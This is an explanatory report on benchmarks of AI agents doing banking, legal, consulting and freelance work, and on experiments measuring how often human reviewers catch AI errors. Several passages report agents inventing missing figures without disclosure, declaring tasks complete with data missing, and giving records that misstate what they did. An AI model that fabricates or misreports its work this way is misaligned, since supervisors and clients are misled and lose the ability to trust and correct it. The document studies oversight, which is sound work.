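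Bankers wrote a rubric for every task, with an average of 150 pass-or-fail criteria. Each criterion is weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical). Another AI agent grades the work by opening the files and inspecting the formulas. Its verdicts matched those of human bankers 88% of the time, slightly more often than the bankers' verdicts matched each other. Bankers also judged how close the work was to something they would send to their boss.

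The best of the nine models was GPT-5.4, but how good it looks depends on which standard one applies to its work:

| Standard | GPT-5.4's result |
|---|---|
| Weighted share of criteria passed | Slightly over half |
| Tasks that needed light edits at most | 16% |
| Tasks that met this standard in all three attempts | 13% |
| Tasks that passed every critical criterion | 2% |
| Outputs that bankers rated ready to send | 0% |

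Lau and colleagues estimated the 16% by finding the rubric score that best matched the bankers' "light edits" and "sendable" ratings and counting the tasks above it. The table still shows why an agent that scores about half hasn't necessarily done half the work. If a valuation has the right structure but the wrong number of shares, the price per share is wrong and the valuation is unusable until someone finds the error.

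Lau and colleagues also read the GPT-5.4 agent's steps to find out why it failed. Faulty code or formulas accounted for 41% of the failures. Another 27% were reasoning errors, often because the agent lacked knowledge of finance. In 18%, the agent gave up looking for data, and in 13% it made up a missing figure without saying so.

Some of these failures would be easier for a supervisor to catch than others. One slide deck used Netflix red when the bank's house style was blue, which anyone would notice. In another, a company's revenue was $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next, which a reviewer would find by comparing the two. In a merger model, the agent added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue. The total might look plausible, and a reviewer would have to trace the formula to see the mistake.

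Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score for presentation, but it typed most of the key values into its spreadsheets as fixed numbers where a banker would have used formulas. If a senior banker changes the interest rate, the values that depend on it don't update. Lau and colleagues call this "absolutely unacceptable" in investment banking. A manager who looked only at the printed pages could miss the problem.

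Part of the problem was missing context. The prompts already explained more about the expected format than a junior would normally be told, but scores still rose significantly when bankers added their profession's conventions and further guidance on layout. The software around the model affected scores less in this test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9% and 53.2% in three agent frameworks, although the slowest took about a quarter longer than the fastest.

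The benchmark still simplifies a real deal. The agent has no access to the bank's templates or old deal files, and nobody comments on its first draft. But the grading may be harsher than an ordinary review, because the rubric writers saw an AI's attempt at each task before writing its rubric, which may have drawn their attention to mistakes typical of AI. The results also predate GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they probably don't reflect the best available agents.

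### Average success and consistency

A supervisor needs to know whether an agent that did a task correctly today will do it correctly next week. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the recruitment company Mercor, checks for consistency by running every task eight times. For the benchmark, teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out client projects for five to ten days, exchanging emails, doing research and writing reports. The files they left behind became the agent's working environment.

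These 33 environments have an average of 166 files each, and their 480 tasks are divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In a legal task that Brand and Burnham describe, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The folders also contain material about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside Europe. Experts who had not written the tasks tried 96 of them and took about 1.4 hours per task on average.

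An AI judge grades each result against about four criteria, and the agent has to meet all of them. The judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of a sample of 747 verdicts. Grading is easier here than in BankerToolBench because 88% of the tasks need only a written answer and many of the banking tasks have a single number as the result.

At launch, the best model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with a pass@1 of 24.0%. Its pass^8 was 13.4%. It passed 36.7% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Together these figures divide the benchmark into three groups:

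| Gemini 3 Flash's record over eight attempts | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Right every time | 13.4% |
| Right sometimes | 23.3% |
| Never right | 63.3% |

If the model had an independent 24% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed on all eight attempts for only about one task in 90,000. Its successes are therefore concentrated in tasks it can do fairly reliably. On the middle group, it was right about 45% of the time.

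This pattern limits what a manager can learn from a single trial. If she picks one of these tasks at random, runs the agent once and gets a correct answer, there is only a 56% chance (13.4 divided by 24.0) that the task is one the agent got right every time. She would learn much more from a second and third run, which take little effort with an agent apart from checking the answers. Repeating the trial is less useful with a human junior, who would remember the answer.

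Two models with the same average can also differ in consistency. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both had a pass@1 of 18.4%, but Claude got 8.8% of tasks right every time, compared with 6.5% for Gemini. Gemini got 37.3% right at least once, compared with 34.0% for Claude. A firm with a cheap and reliable way to recognise a correct answer might prefer to run Gemini several times. Without such a check, Claude would be the better choice, because extra attempts would only give the reviewer more to read.

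BankerToolBench also shows success concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-5.4 met the "light edits" standard on 16% of tasks in one attempt and on 13% in all three attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 16% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 0.4%. An agent that meets the standard on one of these banking tasks usually meets it again when it repeats the task.

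Brand and Burnham report that the best score on APEX-Agents by February 2026 was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect the test's software holds agents back, because a model has to manage 79 tools with unfamiliar commands instead of writing ordinary code. The people who wrote the tasks could also try them on leading models and make the tasks harder. The scores are therefore useful for comparing agents, but an agent might do considerably better on an ordinary week's work.

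### Projects that a client would have to accept

The *Remote Labor Index* uses work that somebody commissioned. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the material from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The 240 projects cover 23 categories, such as architecture, product design, video, data analysis and audio. The median project took the professional about 11.5 hours, and a few very long projects raise the average to 29 hours.

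Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed rubrics were often inadequate for this evaluation, since a design could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

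The best agent at launch had an automation rate of 2.5%. In its July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The test conditions also improved. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. They now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises the work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run. Better conditions alone probably don't explain the rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the first improvements to the software and time limit.

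Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could take over. The judge opened the files in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted its threshold until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier systems matched the human rate of 3.3%. They then applied it to two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overstatement |
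|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | About 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | About 2.3 times |

If these percentages refer to all 240 projects, the judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and people accepted 15. The human evaluators would then have rejected at least 28 of the 43, or about two thirds. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a firm compare two agents. But a firm that used it to decide which work to send to clients would send mostly bad work.

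The judge had looked accurate on the older systems, but its threshold stopped working when the agents improved. A company that tests its automatic checks once and then upgrades the agent could run into the same problem, so it would need to have people grade a new sample after each upgrade.

One architecture project shows what the judge could miss. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to discover this, and AI agents are still weak at operating 3D software. This is the kind of shared blind spot that Catalini and colleagues warn about.

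The projects differ a great deal from office work at a bank or law firm. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that evaluators couldn't examine in a web viewer, such as the parts of software that run on a server, and projects that needed contact with the client. The 15.8% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often Fable 5 could draft an acceptable contract. The benchmark is more useful as evidence about review, because it shows how far an apparently finished product can fall short when someone inspects it as a paying client would.

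### Records that mislead and rules that limit

Much junior work consists of small updates to a company's systems. In an invented example, an agent has to refund a customer who appears twice in the database. Company policy requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500. The agent could choose the wrong record, or choose the right one and ignore the policy.

AutomationBench tests work of this kind. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as a set of 600 public business workflows across 47 simulated applications, with misleading records and policy rules mixed in. A program checks whether the applications are in the right state at the end, so a persuasive final message doesn't help an agent that has changed the wrong entry. This method works only where test designers can specify the correct outcome in advance, which is easier for a refund than for a legal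 opinion.

OpenAI reports a score of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, Claude Opus 5 26.9% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1%. Each figure is the model's best at any effort setting, so an office that uses a cheaper setting may get worse results. Scores have risen quickly, from 17.4% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for its successor, Fable 5.1.

The table has no score for human staff, and even a careful clerk might miss some of the traps. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish an agent that trusted a false record from one that broke a policy or never finished. A supervisor would treat these failures differently, because an unfinished refund is visible in the queue, while a refund to the wrong person may go unnoticed until somebody complains.

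### Does competence carry over to similar tasks?

In the repeated trials in APEX-Agents, an AI agent that succeeded at a task once was much more likely to succeed at the same task again. This supports a narrow version of the assumption supervisors make about juniors, that someone who does one task well will do similar tasks well. Supervisors need more evidence than this to entrust an agent with new tasks.

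Scores vary widely even within investment banking. On average, the agents that Lau and colleagues tested scored 55% on operating models, 47% on discounted cash flow models (which value a company by its expected future cash) and 35% on merger models. Some of these categories have very few tasks. A human junior would probably have uneven results too, and merger models may also be harder for people.

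Comparing models on the same tasks rules out task difficulty as the reason for differences in their scores. In APEX-Agents, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored almost the same in investment banking (27.3% and 26.7%), but in corporate law Gemini scored 25.9% and GPT-5 only 15.3%. Each profession had 160 tasks, so the gap in law is probably not due to chance. A bank that compared the two models only on investment banking tasks would have learned little about which one to use in its legal department.

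The parts of a single piece of work can also differ in quality. In BankerToolBench, Claude Opus 4.6 led on presentation, but its spreadsheets had the fixed-number problem. A supervisor therefore can't safely infer from a neat layout that the calculations are sound. Many managers treat neatness as a sign of care, which may be reasonable when a person has spent hours on both the layout and the figures, but an agent can produce a good layout with almost no effort.

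How hard a task is for people may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI systems. In GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks that take people less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music or testing a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

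In Ide and Talamàs's model, all problems lie on a single scale of difficulty. The GDPval results fit such a scale reasonably well, but those from the Remote Labor Index do not. However, completion time is only a rough measure of difficulty. Brand and Burnham suggest that many of the freelance projects are long because they involve a lot of fiddly detail, which takes more time but not much more skill.

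The benchmarks use professionals' work as the standard, so they can't show whether human juniors would perform more consistently across the same tasks. They do give supervisors a reason to define an agent's permitted tasks narrowly. If an agent has built twenty good cash flow models, a bank has some reason to trust it with that task, but the agent would need a separate trial before the bank let it build merger models with less supervision.

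### Do agents report their own failures?

The second assumption, that juniors know when they are stuck and say so, is harder to judge because most of these tests don't let the agent say it is stuck. Under the APEX-Agents instructions, the agent must attempt the task and "cannot ask for help or further clarification". Brand and Burnham note that APEX-Agents, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all use a single written request, with no later exchange. An agent that would have asked a sensible question in an office has to guess, and a wrong guess counts the same as any other failure.

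In one BankerToolBench task, the agent requested the same unavailable company filing more than ten times. The error message included a suggested command for listing the available filings, but the agent ignored it and declared the task complete with the data still missing. In other tasks, it invented offer prices or estimates of cost savings and presented them as if it had derived them properly. The benchmark did not prevent it from noting that a figure was missing.

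The rubric criteria on transparency come closest to measuring this directly. They cover whether the work shows its data sources and assumptions. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the nine models on these criteria, at 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the criteria for disclosing risks and caveats, at 46%. A reviewer of such work would often have to work out for herself which numbers were guesses.

Agents also tend to check their work too little before they finish. In the GDPval experiments, GPT-5 looked at an image of its finished document in only 15% of runs. After Patwardhan and colleagues added instructions to check the work thoroughly, it did so in 97%. Black squares had appeared in more than half of its PDF files, and the instructions eliminated them. With these instructions and some other changes to the setup, the win rate rose by five percentage points. Serious formatting errors in slides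 fell only from 86% to 64%, so the agent still failed to find or fix some errors even when it looked at the document.

The Center for AI Safety similarly found that agents were too optimistic about their own work. It added a separate critic agent that inspected the work and sent it back for revision, which improved the results. But GPT-5.5 produced its bathroom picture in a test that used this arrangement. The critic can catch some defects that the worker overlooks, but approved work may still contain others.

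Better models are not automatically more reliable. GPT-5.5 had high scores but was also more likely to deliver incorrect output confidently, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. OpenAI claims clear progress with GPT-6 Astra, whose error rate on an internal test of misleading claims about what the model can do was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that Astra asks a question when the answer could change the outcome and waits for a reply before consequential decisions.

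These are the developer's own results, and they concern something slightly different. A model may describe its abilities accurately and still not notice that it has recorded a cost saving as revenue. Until benchmarks of professional work let agents escalate cases and count the failures that agents don't report, deployers have good reason to assume that some failures will look like finished work.

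### Why the scores differ so much

The benchmarks cover different kinds of work and count success differently:

| Task type | Benchmark | Average human time | What counts as success | Best score at launch | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks in 44 occupations | GDPval | 7 hours | An expert judges the work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
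| Junior banking assignments | BankerToolBench | 5 hours | The work needs light edits at most | 16% (GPT-5.4) | 16% (GPT-5.4) |
| Banking questions | APEX-Agents | 1.4 hours (estimate) | The answer meets every criterion | 27.3% (GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) | 30% for all three professions (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Consulting questions | APEX-Agents | 1.7 hours (estimate) | The answer meets every criterion | 22.7% (GPT-5.2) | As above |
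| Corporate law questions | APEX-Agents | 2.4 hours (estimate) | The answer meets every criterion | 25.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) | As above |
| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | A client would accept the work as equal to the freelancer's | 2.5% | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| Updates across business applications | AutomationBench | – | The records are correct at the end | – | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |

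Model age explains only a little of the spread in scores. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval but 16% on BankerToolBench, even though the average GDPval task takes people longer.

Scores differ between benchmarks partly because the briefs leave different amounts of work to the AI system. In GDPval, someone has already chosen the relevant files and described the desired result. In BankerToolBench, the agent has to find much of the data, decide on the method and produce files that agree with each other, so an early mistake can affect all the later work. The Remote Labor Index has clear briefs, like GDPval, so its low scores are most likely due to the difficulty of producing images, sound and 3D models with professional software.

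The standard of success matters at least as much. A grader in GDPval chooses between two documents, so the AI can win with a flawed one if the professional's is worse. A banker who asks whether a document can go to a client judges that document alone. All-or-nothing grading is stricter still. In one task from ShellBench, Koc and colleagues' benchmark of everyday personal tasks, agents had to choose a restaurant for a dinner party and name the files that supported the choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. In 331 attempts, the only fault was a missing source.

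Whether that standard is harsh depends on who uses the result. A friend who wants dinner cares about the restaurant. A supervisor checking an agent's recommendation also needs to know which files it relied on, or she may have to search for the evidence again. Partial credit would hide that extra work, while all-or-nothing grading penalizes leaving out the files as heavily as choosing a closed restaurant.

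The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Lau and colleagues matched their tasks to a survey of junior bankers' work, while APEX-Agents could make its tasks harder for the models of the time. AutomationBench included deliberate traps. None of these scores equals the share of a job that an agent could take over, and Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores would mostly shift people from doing tasks to delegating and checking them.

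Public tasks can also lose their value as a test if developers train models on them. All the tasks in BankerToolBench and APEX-Agents are public, whereas the Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private. As an experiment, Lau and colleagues trained a small model on 80 of their tasks, and its average score on the other 20 rose from 0.03 to 0.14 on a scale of 0 to 1. They ask developers not to train on the benchmark, but a firm comparing published scores can't easily check whether developers have complied.

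A firm can get a more relevant figure from its own past work. It could take thirty finished assignments of one type, run the agent several times on each original request, and have the managers who normally sign off such work judge the results without knowing which came from the agent. It should count separately the outputs the managers would have used unchanged, those that needed light edits, and those that contained an error the agent had not mentioned.

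## Controlled experiments: how well people catch an AI system's mistakes

In the invented credit memo example, the agent's drafts are acceptable 60% of the time. Delegation is worthwhile only if the analyst misses fewer than about 7% of the bad drafts, or about 11% if her own errors are counted too. Researchers running an experiment know where the errors are, so they can measure the share that reviewers miss, which is usually far above 11%.

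### Automation bias before language models

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a banker might approve an AI agent's valuation even though the share count contradicts the company's filing. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. The banker might never look at the share count because the agent flagged only the interest rate.

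In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine that usually works, appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. This is discouraging for offices, where an agent's supervisor is normally an experienced person with plenty of other work.

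Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with help from an AI system. Recruiters with a better system put in less effort, followed its recommendations more readily and judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with a worse one.

A firm that upgrades its agent could have the same problem. Suppose the new version raises the share of acceptable drafts from 60% to 80%, but the reviewer trusts it more and misses 30% of the bad drafts instead of 10%. The share of all drafts that are bad but still go out rises from 4% to 6%.

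### Doctors who receive wrong suggestions

Medicine has some of the clearest recent measurements. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

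| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. A hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told which radiologists could catch an error. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right.

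The researchers supplied the suggestions, so the study measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a real product. It also compares their performance with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well they would have done unaided.

A smaller simulation had 20 radiology residents assess written breast imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an odds ratio of 0.09 for training level, meaning the more senior residents' odds of showing automation bias were less than a tenth of the juniors'. With so few residents, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but its direction matches the mammogram results. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are vulnerable still holds, but expertise can reduce the problem considerably.

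*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while incorrect support made people less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check independently. People checking an AI system's work may therefore be least critical when errors are hardest to find.

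A randomised trial in cardiology had more encouraging results. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. When a cardiologist oversaw the model, they caught most of the hallucinations, and the assessments had fewer errors overall.

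The cardiologists described many of the hallucinations as mild. In one case, the model reported a feature of a heart scan that the records didn't explicitly mention. A doctor could catch this by comparing the model's text with the records, which is probably easier than deciding whether a mammogram rating is wrong. The 6.5% figure includes only the hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so the true rate may be higher.

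### Checking an agent's step-by-step record

An agent's supervisor usually has more to check than a single rating. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people review an agent's work. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web, runs code and keeps a record of its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology firm, all with some experience of AI agents.

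In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in at any time. One of the nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart was wrong, as were five of the ten attempts to collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site. The hardest task was calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts failed.

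The agent's most common fault in the aquarium task was estimating the youth ticket price when it couldn't find it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

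In the failed pizza order, the agent's record listed three added items, but the cart contained only two. The participant read the record and believed it, though the cart would have provided independent evidence. Other participants saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Participants also complained that the record was long and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways of summarising it: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a cited answer that linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

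Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited answer and 65% with the specification. They took almost nine minutes per answer with the specification and about six and a half with each of the others. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Managers also consider process when they ask a junior to describe how they approached a task. A sensible plan is some evidence of competence, but an agent can follow one and still make a mistake in a single step, such as copying the wrong price.

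For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard record and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

| | Standard record | New interface |
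|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows are inferred from the published averages. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. They caught the same number of errors as before, but did so about 15% faster.

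Participants using the standard record were noticeably less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, so a firm could have used low confidence to decide which work to recheck. With the new interface, this difference disappeared, and low confidence no longer helped identify mistakes.

One likely reason is the green tick beside each requirement marked as complete. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. Participants tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

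With only 12 people, these results are imprecise. The confidence interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, and the interval for misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. The safest conclusion is that a clearer display doesn't necessarily improve checking.

Participants missed 46% of the wrong answers in both conditions. At that rate, using the agent in the credit memo example would take an average of about 669 minutes per memo, compared with 240 for the analyst working alone (ignoring her own errors). An analyst who spends a careful hour checking a memo should catch more errors than someone with five minutes and a web search, but she would have to catch far more for the agent to be worth using.

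### The same document with a different author

The radiologists and the Microsoft participants knew that they were reviewing a machine's work. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether managers check identical work differently depending on who they think produced it. The researchers, from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, recruited managers in human resources and finance and gave each one 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents that contained planted errors.

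One group of managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another group read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that reported to them and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The third group read that the author was Alex, a recent human hire who also reported to them. The analysis covers 813 managers.

The tool group caught 41% of the errors. The AI employee and human employee labels changed this by less than half a percentage point on average, so the experiment does not support the idea that managers generally check a machine's work less carefully than a person's. However, 22% of the tool group couldn't correctly identify the author afterwards, which would weaken any effect of the label.

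Results differed for managers whose firms already listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. In a preceding survey of 1,261 managers, 23% worked at such firms.

| Managers at firms with AI agents on the chart | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a second review when asking could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
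| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the change by saying that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet usually think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve had made it. She thinks the managers who asked for more reviews were passing the job on to someone else.

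A kinder interpretation is that some managers with the AI employee label may have realised that they had checked badly. Managers earned money for requesting a second review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost money if they had caught more. In firms with agents on the chart, managers with the AI employee label made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often than those with the tool label.

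The extra reviews could also make up for the weaker checking. If the second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, and the two people's misses are unrelated, both groups would catch about 49% of errors in total, but the firm would pay for 44% more second reviews to get the same result. When a second review was free, 98% of the tool group requested one, compared with 45% when it could cost them money.

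The results for this subgroup warrant caution because it contained perhaps 60 managers per label, and firms that put AI agents on a chart differ from other firms in many ways. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern. The March 2026 draft is marked as preliminary.

Summaries of the study often don't say which subgroup of managers a result applies to. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors in a study of more than 1,200 managers, but doesn't mention that most of them showed no such effect. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that managers looked most carefully at work by a human. In the March draft, this was true only at firms with agents on their org chart, where managers caught about 12 percentage points more errors when the work was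 labeled as a human's than when it was labeled as an AI employee's.

Other studies of responsibility don't all agree. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. They took more responsibility when working with the AI. But they read about a scenario and moved a slider, whereas the managers in the other experiment had just reviewed actual documents.

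How much people blame an AI may depend more on its freedom to act than on what it is called. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated the blame due to a human, a language model and an "agentic tool". When the AI had little agency, the human scored 93, the language model 48 and the agentic tool 50, so the AI's name made no detectable difference. At a medium level of agency, the human's score fell to 28 and the language model's rose to 70. A supervisor who lets an agent do more on its own may therefore feel less responsible for the results, even though her professional duties haven't changed.

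### Which remedies improve checking

A supervisor could form her own view before seeing the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and co-authors tested several designs that made people think first, including one in which they decided before seeing the AI's suggestion. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Before opening an agent's valuation of a company, a banker could write down a plausible range for the share price. This takes a few minutes and would expose a large error, whereas valuing the whole company herself would use up the time the agent saved.

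Explanations from the AI are a weaker remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The "reasonable process" that misled the Microsoft participants illustrates how this could happen.

Making verification easier has saved time more clearly than it has helped people catch errors. The linked interface cut the time for a successful check by 41 seconds but did not change the number of errors caught. A firm might still gain if reviewers spent the saved time on further checks. Participants valued the list of assumptions, and several wanted to know which sources the agent had not consulted. Both are reasonable to ask for, because a record of completed steps does not show searches the agent never made.

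Some experimental evidence suggests that people do better when an AI system states its uncertainty. In a 2024 study, Sunnie Kim and co-authors gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less and answered more questions correctly. But the agents in BankerToolBench sometimes invented figures without saying so, and a reviewer who had learned to look for warnings might trust those figures more because they came without one.

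Planting errors is the best way for a firm to measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains the problem with random samples using an example about AI graders that applies equally to people. If 20 of 1,000 pieces of work are defective, a random sample of 100 will contain about two defects, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 planted errors, one miss changes it by only 2.5 points. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons into X-rays of bags. Wiles and colleagues planted errors only to measure detection, so their experiment can't show whether planting errors regularly would make managers more careful.

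In these studies, reviewers' experience made a larger difference than any change to the display. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. But the researchers compared existing groups, so part of the gap could come from which radiologists stay in the profession.

Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms give every agent a named human owner and set minimum standards for review. Both recommendations are consistent with the finding that managers felt less responsible for an AI employee's work, but the experiment tested labels, not ownership rules. A follow-up could make each manager the named owner of some documents but not others, then compare how many errors they catch in each set.

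### From short tests to months of routine review

Reviewers in these experiments had unusually many errors to find. Half the answers in the third Microsoft study were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 later mammogram suggestions, and all the documents in the managers' experiment contained mistakes. An agent used in an office might make a serious error in one piece of work in fifty. After a month of clean drafts, a reviewer may expect the next one to be clean, and the results from Dell'Acqua's recruiters suggest that she would then check less.

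Participants may also have tried harder than they would at work. In the third Microsoft study, many redid the task themselves in the browser. Several said they would want something quicker in everyday life, especially when little was at stake, and one said they can "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems.

Other features of the experiments probably make reviewers look worse than they are. The managers had about four minutes per document, whereas experts reviewing AI work in GDPval took 109 minutes on average. The managers also had no personal knowledge of the business units in the budgets. A finance director who knows that a factory closed in March would notice if the budget included its costs until December.

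Supervisors can learn over time how an agent tends to behave, but a one-hour test gives them little chance to do so. Participants in the first Microsoft study expected that with more practice they would know where to focus their checks. Supervisors who review an agent's work for months might therefore catch more mistakes than participants did in the experiments, as long as the agent's errors stay similar. After an upgrade, they may keep checking for old mistakes while the new version makes different ones.

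One trial in real clinics found less deference to AI than the laboratory studies would predict. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The physicians evidently didn't copy the AI's assessments wholesale. However, the comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they would have caught, because the notes would also look similar if the physicians had ignored its reports.

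To learn more about how reviewers' performance changes over time, a firm could plant a few errors a month in ordinary AI drafts for half a year and compare how many its reviewers catch in the first month and the last. If it upgraded the AI agent for only half of the teams midway through, it could also test whether better drafts make reviewers less careful. The firm would have to remove every planted error before the work reached a client.

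## Work records: what happened to output, review and errors

Most reviewers in the controlled experiments worked for about an hour on errors the researchers already knew about. Software companies have much longer records, because their tools log who wrote each change to a program, who approved it and when. These logs show how supervision changes when AI starts producing most of the work. Their main weakness is that they contain only the errors somebody noticed.

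### A company that set out to double its output

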